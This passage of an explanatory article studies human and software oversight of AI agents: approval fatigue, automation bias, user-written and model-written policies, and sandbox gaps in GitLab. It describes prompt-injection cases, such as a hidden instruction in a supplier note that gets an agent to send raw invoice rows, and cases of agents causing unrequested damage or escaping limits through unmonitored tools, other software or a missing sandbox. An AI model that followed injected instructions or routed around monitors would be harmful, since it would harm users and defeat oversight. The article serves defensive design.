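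The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor decided when the dangerous prompt would appear, so some of the fall could reflect differences between testers with short and long sessions rather than fatigue.

The result also calls for caution because Anthropic commissioned the comparison and sells the product that did better. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a destructive command couldn't damage their own work. A developer with a customer's database at stake might read more closely. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care.

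The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier to catch for a reviewer that judges mainly from the text of a command. Auto mode did much worse in Ji and colleagues' tests, where the danger depended on whose job the agent was cancelling. Anthropic also doesn't report how often either side refused harmless commands in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

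These objections affect the comparison more than they strengthen the case for manual approval. Even if developers with something at stake caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve nearly half of them.

### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would also approve, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections probably concern the approach rather than any danger, but they are better evidence of whether users pay attention, because people have to read a plan before they can disagree with it.

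Many users have turned off some or all of the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules cover every Python or Node command. If an employer relies on developers to approve dangerous commands, some of those commands may therefore run without anyone being asked.

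Anthropic also compared the harm under manual approval and under auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale of 0 to 10, a 7 meant damage to a production system, such as deleting rows from a live database. Unrequested harm at that level or above appeared in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level.

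Those users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Developers who work on production systems may prefer to approve actions by hand, and their sessions would contain more serious harm in either mode. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged trivial cases more often in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower there even if auto mode prevented none. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode reduces harm. It is better evidence that human approval doesn't reliably prevent harm, since the serious harm in the manual sessions happened while a person was approving the agent's actions.

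### Reports of damaged files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) looked at how approval fails. They collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, mostly GitHub issues, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described attacks that someone had demonstrated or weaknesses that could lead to harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

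Shortcomings in user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the harmful action went ahead on automatic approval, so the user made no decision about it. Often the user had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31 reports, including a few of those 80, the prompt contained too little information for the user to make a decision. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 reports and weaknesses in the harness to 218, so many of the reports had more than one cause.

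Zhong and colleagues reproduce an approval request from Codex that shows how hard these requests can be to read. The user had asked the agent to replace one word in a file. Codex asked the user to approve a shell script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, replaced the word and searched the result. The user had to work through the whole script to learn that it would change one word.

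A short command such as `python3 setup.py` can be just as hard to judge, because any harm would come from the script it runs. Even a rested, attentive reviewer would have trouble judging it without opening the file.

The survey can't show how often people catch the dangerous action, because people post about disasters and hardly anyone reports having read a prompt and refused it.

### How developers decide

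Developers' own accounts suggest that they commonly approve agents' actions without checking them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they "often" or "very often" approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services.

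Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were about as likely as others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%, a difference that could easily be chance). One likely reason is that developers can return to finished code, whereas an approval prompt interrupts other work and concerns an action that hasn't happened yet. Reviewing the code also won't reveal that a command sent out a password, because the command leaves no trace there.

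Developers who were aware of the risks didn't review actions more closely either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many actions they approve. Wu and colleagues suggest that some developers may rely on watching the agent and interrupting it instead. Developers can't do this when the agent runs unattended.

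For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time, a figure the researchers think is an underestimate. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

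About three-quarters of their respondents (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If people really do this, a harness can take advantage of it by leaving out the routine prompts that wear them down. But Salerno and colleagues warn against using past clicks to decide which prompts to leave out, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. A harness that stopped asking the shop's owner about large refunds because she had approved the last 30 might be relying on approvals she gave only because she was tired.

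Both studies rely on self-reports, and neither used a random sample. The figures also measure habits rather than mistakes, since approving a familiar, harmless action without reading it can be sensible.

### Why attention fails

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps as the session went on. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* summarises later vigilance research that found the same effect for other rare, unpredictable signals. A dangerous command among dozens of routine ones is a signal of this kind.

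People who supervise a reliable system also come to expect it to be right. This complacency can affect even someone who has just started watching, and a more reliable agent can make its supervisor less likely to catch errors. When one refund in ten is wrong, the shop's owner sees several errors a week and knows what they look like, but if the rate falls to one in a thousand, she may go months without seeing any and have little reason to expect the next one.

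Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Most developers who use an agent are in this situation, since they start it so they can do something else. Complacency affected both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

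Automation bias leads to two kinds of error when a system gives imperfect advice. People miss a problem because the system didn't point it out, or they follow wrong advice. The shop's owner might miss the late parcel because the agent's summary describes the whole refund as being for the lamp. She might also approve a refund the agent recommends even though the order record in front of her shows that the customer never paid.

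Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. So the awareness of automation bias that the EU's AI Act calls for probably won't protect overseers on its own. Adding a second approver may not help much either, especially if each expects the other to read the request. Operators have more to gain from giving overseers fewer decisions and making the evidence easier to check.

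### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simple formula to explore how many actions a harness should send to a person. It gives the reviewer's reliability *r*, meaning the chance that she catches a dangerous action, when the action is the *n*th one she reviews:

```
r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))
```

*C* is her capacity, the number of reviews she can do before she begins to tire. Up to that point she catches everything. Each further review lowers her reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

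A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is perfectly reliable for her first 25 reviews. Her reliability then falls by 0.02 with each further review, to 0.5 at the 50th (1 − 0.02 × 25) and 0.2 at the 65th (1 − 0.02 × 40). It stays at 0.2 however many more she does.

Suppose the shop's owner stays up to answer all 160 prompts from a night of 40 complaints, and the dangerous calls are spread evenly among them. Her reliability averages 42% over the night, so she catches 42% of the dangerous calls. Now suppose a rule sends her only 40 of the calls, including 80% of the dangerous ones. Her reliability over 40 prompts averages 94%, so she catches about 75% of all dangerous calls (0.8 × 0.94), even though a fifth of them never reach her.

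The benefit depends on how well the rule picks out dangerous calls. If it chose 40 calls at random, they would include only a quarter of the dangerous ones, and she would catch about 24% of the total, less than if she answered every prompt. In this example, the rule has to select at least 45% of the dangerous calls to beat asking about everything. Routine prompts reduce the number she catches because they use up her attention before a dangerous call appears.

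Turan ran a simulation with 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk and a language model scored the others. The simulated harness sent every action that scored above a cut-off to the reviewer and allowed the rest. Turan tried different cut-offs.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to her at the best setting | Dangerous actions that got through at that setting | Dangerous actions that got through when she reviewed everything |
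|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This simulation used no human reviewers. Turan says the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that the formula's shape is assumed rather than fitted to data. Large shares of dangerous actions got through partly because the cases were deliberately difficult and the scoring model handled them poorly. The labels are also open to dispute because they are Turan's own. When a language model judged the same actions as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, its three sets of judgments matched only moderately on which actions were risky.

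Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, as Turan's model predicts, but they started from a much lower rate. They caught about 17% early on, when the reviewer in the model would have caught all of them, and their rate had fallen by more than two-thirds after 50 prompts. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. Operators can conclude from the model that routine prompts reduce safety as well as taking time, but they shouldn't use it to set the number of prompts a person can handle.

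### Decisions that people can judge

People are better at catching dangerous actions when they have few decisions to make, can see what each action would do, and have a reason to care about the answer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of the approval prompt matters. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe.

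One type of request looked harmless on its own. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the next step gives the user no reason to refuse.

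Hossain and colleagues compared four prompts, with 20 people using each. The fullest prompt repeated the user's original restriction and stated the consequence in a sentence, which was that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. It contained the same facts as the prompt with a complete log. Software that recorded the agent's actions produced the sentence about the consequence, so it didn't depend on the agent's own description.

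| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The effect of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, people did 7.9 percentage points better with the statement than with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The statement made no difference when the danger arose through several intermediate steps, as people approved seven of 30 such requests with either version.

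Even with the short description, people here refused 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's participants, who also faced only a modest number of requests, blocked about 60% of overreach when they approved actions one by one. The studies differ in many ways, but the pattern fits the vigilance research. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers made 12 decisions and met danger in half of them, so they had reason to stay alert. People would probably miss more with the same prompts in a real queue, where nearly every request is harmless.

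Better prompts take about twice as long to answer, so they are practical only if there are few of them. At 33 seconds each, the 160 prompts from the shop's night would take nearly an hour and a half, while the eight refunds above $50 would take under five minutes. In addition to the customer's message and the order record, each prompt could show the owner a sentence such as "This would refund the lamp and an earlier parcel," generated by software that compares the refund with the order.

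The options for responding to an approval request also matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research systems and commercial products, describes tools that let the user edit an action's arguments before approving it. With such a tool, the owner could reduce a $159 refund to the $64 the customer paid for the lamp. If she can only approve or refuse, she must either overpay him or leave him without a refund.

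For longer jobs, some products ask people to approve larger pieces of work instead of single steps. The same survey describes Devin, a coding agent that asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code change. The rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people think about decisions of this size. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who inspect diffs, which show what has changed in a file, less often approved destructive commands and access to sensitive data. This is only a correlation, and developers who inspect diffs may simply be more careful.

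Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back every change an agent makes to files until the user commits it at the end. During the run, it asks the user only about sensitive access, such as reading a private key, because that can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. In 11 further tasks, a command had a hidden destructive side effect. YoloFS showed the agent what each command had changed, and in eight of these tasks the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job, so the user would have to spot it in the final review.

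## Whether the rules can be written in advance

People can write rules when they have time to think. The shop's owner can set her refund limits on a quiet afternoon, when she isn't tired from answering 40 prompts. But she has to set them before she has seen the complaints, and as Palumbo and colleagues point out, a monitor can't recover a condition the policy omits.

Developers can write fixed rules for every job an agent does, and users can write their own. A model can also derive rules from each task, or a system can learn them from past failures. None of them has all the information needed to write the rules.

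### Developers and their written policies

Developers already write many rules for their agents, mostly as prose. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public files of developers' standing instructions to Claude Code, in which a language model identified 870 security rules. Yan estimates that Claude Code's built-in controls could fully enforce only about 4–16% of them, depending on how exactly a control has to match the rule.

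For example, one file included an instruction not to run `rails credentials`, which a single deny rule can block. It also included an instruction never to commit secrets or tokens. The built-in controls check commands and file paths but can't read the contents of a commit, so the developer would need a separate program to scan for passwords. The two instructions look alike in the file, with no indication that the second takes more work to enforce. Yan counted only controls that require no new code, so software could enforce more of the rules than estimated. The files also came from a search ranked by relevance, so they may not be typical.

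A model can translate a written policy into enforceable rules. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl and Maisel (2026) used a model to write such rules in AWS's Cedar language. On a benchmark for medical agents, the model's rules covered substantially more of the written policy than rules that earlier researchers had coded by hand.

Translated rules need checking before use. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a mid-sized open-weight model to translate τ²-Bench's airline and retail policies into rules. About 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail rules had faults that would have kept them from working properly. One clause required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until then, including the two lookup tools the agent needed for authentication. Another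 proposed rule would have made the agent ask permission to check a flight's status.

Ordinary code found these faults by comparing each rule with the tools' descriptions, then repaired or discarded the faulty rules. A more powerful model made some of the same mistakes, so the check is needed even with a better translator. With the corrected rules in force, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer.

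It is harder to show that a rule matches the policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem (2026)* explains that the two would have to give the same decision in every situation the system could reach, which nobody can check directly because ordinary language is ambiguous. If the shop's policy promises refunds for broken goods, someone has to decide whether a scratched lamp counts as broken. A model that translates the policy into a rule will make that decision, perhaps without the owner realizing there was one to make.

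### Starting from what could go wrong

The shop's original limits left customers' addresses unprotected. The owner could look for such gaps systematically with a hazard analysis, which starts from possible harms and works back to the rules. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which engineers use in aviation and for autonomous vehicles. It looks for harm that arises when parts of a system interact, even if each part works correctly. For an agent, the steps are:

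1. List everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it.
2. Write down what each of them values, and turn each value into a possible loss.
3. Work out what the agent could do to cause that loss.
4. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.
5. Turn the requirements into exact rules about where data may go and in what order the agent may call its tools.

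One example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent emails a colleague to move a meeting and reveals the reason. This happens without a tool failure or an attacker. To protect the user's privacy, the analysis derives a rule that an email may not contain event details that are private from its recipient. The other attendees want to know about changes promptly, so a second rule requires the agent to email each of them after every change.

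Thinking about customers' privacy would lead the shop's owner to write a rule about addresses. If she also lists people who already own the shop's products and thinks about their safety, she might count refunds by product, which could have alerted her to the lamps that were smoking.

Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules by how software should enforce them. Some flows are forbidden, some are required, some may go ahead without approval, and some need a user's confirmation. To apply the rules, the software needs labels that show, for example, which data is private. Current tools don't supply these labels reliably, so Doshi and colleagues propose making them compulsory in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools.

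Doshi and colleagues have so far tested only a formal model of the design. A program searched all possible runs up to a certain length and found that private data could leak without the rules but not with them. This doesn't show that people doing the analysis would identify the right losses. The researchers favour agents with a narrow job because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for one that might be asked to do anything.

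### Rules that users write

No developer analyses the particular fears and preferences of each person who uses a general assistant, so several products let users set their own rules. Yan tested how well this works in a preregistered study, publicly committing to the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main data. In August 2026, 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

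Each participant used one of three designs. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. In the third, participants wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" before the day began for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Five necessary actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

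| | Approval of every action | Model refers some actions | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. They blocked 14.5 points less than the design with the model, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants completed nearly all the necessary actions in all three designs. The rules cut the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time overall, and their outcomes matched participants'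 earlier preferences no better than the model's did.

Participants put off most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions proposed to this group, 199 produced a prompt, and participants explicitly approved 133 of those. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, for a total of 148 that ran.

People avoided firm rules partly because a single category could include both necessary and unnecessary actions. Under "spend money", the assistant proposed a necessary $35 ride to the airport and the unnecessary lounge pass. "Allow" would have permitted both, and "never" would have blocked both. But 23 of 35 participants also chose "ask" for private data, where every action in the study was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing necessary. They didn't know what the assistant would propose, and a firm rule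 may have looked riskier to them than it was.

#### How far to trust the result

Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited more people only for the group that wrote rules, and those people might have differed from the rest. The extra recruitment didn't create the result, though. In the original randomised sample, which had just 16 people in that group, the rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than approval of every action (95% interval 9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points less than the design with the model.

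The study can't show why people who had written rules approved more of what they were asked about. Part of the reason may be that their "never" rules had already blocked actions they would probably have refused. That can't explain the whole difference, because more overreaching actions ran in this group even when the automatic blocks are counted.

Some participants may also have welcomed the extra help. All 31 people whose rules produced a prompt about phoning the airport approved the call, as did most people in the other groups. This is harder to argue for actions that participants had ruled out beforehand. They were asked about 56 overreach actions to which they had earlier said "never", and they approved 24. No real money or messages were at stake, so people might be more careful with their own.

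### "Ask" when nobody can answer

An "ask" rule can't work as intended when an agent runs unattended. If the user is asleep, the harness has to allow the action, deny it or hold it until morning. One can roughly estimate the effect of each choice from Yan's counts, assuming that people kept the same rules.

| What "ask" becomes | Overreach that runs unattended, of 245 | Necessary actions that run unattended, of 385 |
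|---|---|---|
| Allow | 214 (87%) | 374 (97%) |
| Deny | 15 (6%) | 192 (50%) |
| Wait | 15 (6%), with 199 held | 192 (50%), with 182 held |

Treating "ask" as "allow" means the rules stop almost nothing. Treating it as "deny" is safe but leaves half the necessary work undone. Treating it as "wait" has the same result overnight and leaves each user about eleven decisions in the morning. These participants would have approved two-thirds of the overreach they were shown. Some necessary actions would also come too late, such as booking a 6 a.m. ride to the airport that the user doesn't approve until seven.

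People might write firmer rules if they knew nobody would be there to answer. Yan suggests showing users examples of the actions an "ask" rule would send back to them, and offering narrower rules, such as one that allows messages to a particular recipient. Both ideas would help with overnight work. Another suggestion, a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action, would protect only users who are awake.

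### Matching tools to the rules

Even a firm rule such as "never delete anything" depends on software that can identify which tools delete things. An agent may have hundreds of tools from different makers, and a tool called `manage_records` might read, change or erase them. Yan built a proxy in which a language model reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs, then labels the likely consequences of using it. The proxy stores the labels and applies the user's rules to them. Yan checked the labels used in the study, so mistakes by the model couldn't have affected the results.

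Yan tested the labelling on 120 tools, using labels from three people as the reference. In a simulation with a "never" rule for each type of action, the model missed 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. When the proxy sent uncertain cases to the user instead, misses fell to 11% and unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. Most of the mistakes remained because the model had labelled those tools with high confidence.

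The test deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the miss rate might be lower in an ordinary collection. But it included no tools with descriptions written to mislead, and a dishonest tool maker could write one. The labels also describe what a tool can do in general, not what a particular call will do. Yan concludes that the model isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The shop's owner has only a handful of tools, so she could check every label herself before the first night.

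### A new policy for each task

Many of the participants' difficulties came from writing rules for tasks they hadn't seen. Sapien avoids this because its model writes each policy after the user makes the request. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) had earlier proposed such contextual policies in *Contextual Agent Security*, with a system called Conseca.

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. Conseca gives the policy-writing model her request, the tools' documentation and information that the developer has marked as trusted, such as her contacts' addresses. In simplified form, the model returns a policy like this:

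```
send_email
    allowed: yes
    sender:    contains "alice"
    recipient: contains "@work.com"
    subject:   contains "urgent"
delete_email
    allowed: no
```

Each entry comes with a reason in plain English, which the agent receives if ordinary code refuses a call.

The policy-writing model never sees the text of Alice's emails. If it did, an attacker could email her that urgent messages must also go to an outside address, and the model might add that address to the policy. The code would then enforce the attacker's rule along with Alice's. An attacker's email can still mislead the agent, but it can't change the policy. Developers have to decide which other data to trust. File names and contacts help the model write a tighter policy, but someone could plant instructions in any source they add.

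Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 email and file tasks with an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an early-2024 model. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none under a fixed policy that blocked all changes. They also planted an email with an instruction to forward messages about security problems. Conseca blocked all forwarding unless the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This was a preliminary test with one planted instruction, so it is weak evidence of how Conseca would cope with a determined attacker.

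Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge two basic limits. A policy is only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants and what the task requires, and the model can't anticipate actions that depend on information it isn't allowed to see. In the Sapien tests, for example, a policy used the name "London Luxury Hotel" because the user had, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". They also note that a policy repeats the user's mistakes, so if someone asks the agent to delete the wrong file, the policy permits it.

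The user can review a contextual policy before leaving, which suits overnight work. She should read the conditions as well as the reasons, because the two can differ. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's example, the reason limits replies to people on the work email list, but the condition accepts any address at the company.

#### Requests that leave out the recipient

Yu and colleagues found a related weakness in Progent, which has a model write and update a policy for each task, when they compared it with their own fixed rules. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time with no defence, 5.6% with Progent and never with the fixed rules. All 16 attacks that got past Progent involved user requests that didn't give the recipient's account, such as a request to refund someone by sending them "the difference". The policy therefore couldn't restrict payments to the right account, and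 it allowed payments to the attacker's.

The fixed rules came from a general policy that allowed payments only to people the user had named or paid before. This protected her however she worded her instructions, but it also blocked a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill itself. In eight of 288 attacked runs, the agent made a payment the attacker had requested, which the rule allowed because the user had paid the recipient before. Without an attack, the agent completed 70.8% of tasks with the fixed rules and 62.5% with Progent, but with 16 tasks the difference could easily be chance.

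### Rules learned from failures

After an agent makes a mistake, its operator can write a rule against repeating it. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates this. It gives a model the records of failed and successful runs and has it fill in a form for one of six types of rule. One type requires a certain action to come before another, and another blocks an action that the agent has just tried without effect. A fixed program turns the completed form into a check, so the model never writes the code that enforces the rule.

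The system then replays the old runs to see what the new rule would have blocked. It accepts the rule only if it would have:

- intervened in at least 30% of the failed runs
- blocked no more than 15% of the useful actions in runs that went reasonably well
- blocked no more than 10% of the actions in successful runs.

If a rule fails this test, the model receives the actions the rule wrongly blocked or missed and tries again, up to three rounds in all.

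Zhao and colleagues tested the rules in text-based simulations. In one set of science tasks, an agent had to select the thermometer before the object it was testing, because the wrong order could end the experiment at once. Agents broke rules like this in 70% of runs, whether or not their instructions included the correct rule. Enforcing the rule reduced violations to zero, and in a shopping simulation they fell from 40% to 1%. A working check should stop the violations it covers, so the average scores are better evidence that the rules helped. They rose by 10.1 and 8.0 points on a 100-point scale.

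The replay test needs successful runs as well as failures. In an early attempt with only failed runs, the model wrote a shopping rule that wrongly interfered with 61.4% of successful runs. Yu and colleagues used a similar replay to find a rule that was correctly formed but would have refused 95.9% of one tool's calls in successful runs. Operators can use this test no matter who wrote the rule. The shop's owner could replay last month's complaints with a proposed limit in place and see which honest customers it would have turned away.

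The system produced acceptable rules for only 10 of the 30 types of science task. Most of the rejected rules wouldn't have blocked anything in the failed runs, which suggests that the model had trouble turning an explanation of a failure into a rule that would have prevented it. Making another type of rule available didn't improve coverage.

Learning from failures also requires that a failure happens and that someone or something recognises it. The simulations score every run, but nobody marks the shop's $95 refund for the late parcel as wrong. If the agent sends out a customer's address, a new rule can protect only later customers. The owner would do better to provoke such failures in a test copy of the shop, where the customers and the money aren't real.

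### What the owner can't put into a rule

Some of the owner's requirements depend on what a message means or on facts that her records don't contain. She can replace these requirements with conditions that software can check, but the conditions aren't equivalent to the original requirements.

| What the owner wants | A rule that software could check | What the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only what the customer asked for | Refund one order per complaint and hold any others | Delays a customer with two broken orders, and pays if the agent picks the wrong one |
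| Refund only goods that arrived broken | Refund only orders delivered in the last 30 days | Pays a customer who lies about the damage |
| Be generous to customers the shop has let down | Raise the limit after a late delivery | Misses rude service, and rewards customers who didn't mind the delay |
| Stop if something looks dangerous | Hold refunds after five complaints about one product | Ignores the first four reports of smoke |

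The rule in the first row would have stopped the $95 refund, because the agent had already refunded the lamp under the same complaint. Applying this rule doesn't require understanding what the customer meant. The second requirement is different, because even a person with plenty of time to read the message might not know whether the lamp was broken. The owner could ask for a photograph, but someone would still have to judge whether it showed her lamp and whether the damage happened in the post.

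The last two requirements depend on judgements she hasn't fully made. She may not know how generous she wants to be until she reads a complaint about a ruined birthday present. For complaints like that, she could have the agent collect the order record and the customer's message and leave the amount blank until morning.

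## How enforced limits fail in operation

Even if the shop's owner sets exactly the refund limit she wants, the software may never apply it, and she could lose money overnight. The software may also apply the limit correctly and still leave a customer worse off than if the agent had never opened his complaint.

### Limits that do not apply

Complete mediation, where every action goes through the monitor, is easiest to achieve when the system is first set up. The shop's monitor covers the refund tool. If a colleague later connects the agent to a tool that issues gift cards, the refund cap still works as written, but calls to the new tool don't pass through it. The agent can then give away the shop's money overnight without adding to the refund total.

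An agent can also act through other software. Suppose it keeps a spreadsheet of goodwill payments, and every Friday the accounts program pays whatever the spreadsheet lists. The sandbox lets the agent write the file, which is harmless in itself. The accounts program makes the payment days later, outside the sandbox and with its own permissions. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) reports that several attacks on coding agents used files this way, and that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, calls the weakness a "trust handoff". Operators therefore need to know which programs act on an agent's output as well as which tools it can call.

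Enforced limits can miss code that runs before the monitor starts. GitLab, a platform for storing, testing and releasing software, lets each project supply a setup script that prepares the machine for an agent's job. According to GitLab's *Security considerations*, this script runs outside the sandbox with the access token of whoever started the job. Anyone who can edit the project's configuration file can therefore run commands with the rights of a colleague who starts a job, whatever limits apply to the agent afterwards.

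Enforced limits also fail if the agent can change them. If the harness kept the night's running total in the agent's working folder, for example, the agent could edit it. An earlier version of GitLab's sandbox mixed the platform's configuration with the agent's temporary files. GitLab's *Allow /tmp writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* describes the fix, which moved the sandbox's settings to a folder the agent can't write to. GitLab also reads a project's sandbox configuration only from the main version of the code, so an agent's edit to the file in its own copy has no effect until someone merges it.

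An agent can use a permitted service to get around its limits, as when Cowork uploaded files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own servers. If the service has a security flaw, the agent may be able to do more than the service normally allows. GitLab points out that an agent that takes over an allowed service can use its connections, including ones the sandbox would have refused. Long allowlists make these failures more likely. One GitLab setting, off by default, opens more than 100 outside domains that developers commonly need. They include file storage at Amazon and Google, where anyone can open an account, and GitLab warns that these domains could be used to take data out.

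### GitLab's sandbox

Every control depends on other software, which may be missing when a job starts. GitLab's sandbox uses Sandbox Runtime, a program from Anthropic that restricts an agent's access to files and the network. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the job's packaged software must include Sandbox Runtime, the job must run on a machine that GitLab calls a runner, and the operating system must let the job create its isolated environment.

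If the sandboxing program is missing or can't create the sandbox, the job runs without it by default. The network rules then no longer apply, so the agent can connect to any address the machine can reach, and the log shows a warning. GitLab's documentation calls this a "graceful fallback" that keeps jobs running while alerting the user. The alert does little good at night, because nobody reads the log until morning. Even then, people mostly read logs when a job has failed, and an unprotected job can finish without failing.

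Owners had no setting to stop an agent's jobs, called flows, from running without a sandbox until version 19.6, which GitLab (2026) announced in November. The owner of a group of projects can now tick "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". A job without a sandbox then fails with an error giving the reason, and individual projects can't switch the requirement off.

The same release introduced a test version of scheduled jobs, which run in the background as often as every 15 minutes. GitLab added a page that shows what ran, how often it succeeded and why a run failed. A job that stopped because it had no sandbox should appear there as a failure, while one that completed its task without a sandbox would presumably count as a success. Failing closed therefore prevents the unprotected run and also lets the owner see that something is wrong with her sandbox.

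The requirement only checks whether the job can find a command called `srt`, which starts the sandbox. A project that supplies its own software package or setup script also controls which program has that name, so GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation for those projects. GitLab recommends a firewall on the machine or its network for jobs that may run without a sandbox. A firewall limits connections whether or not the sandbox starts, and the project's configuration file can't remove it.

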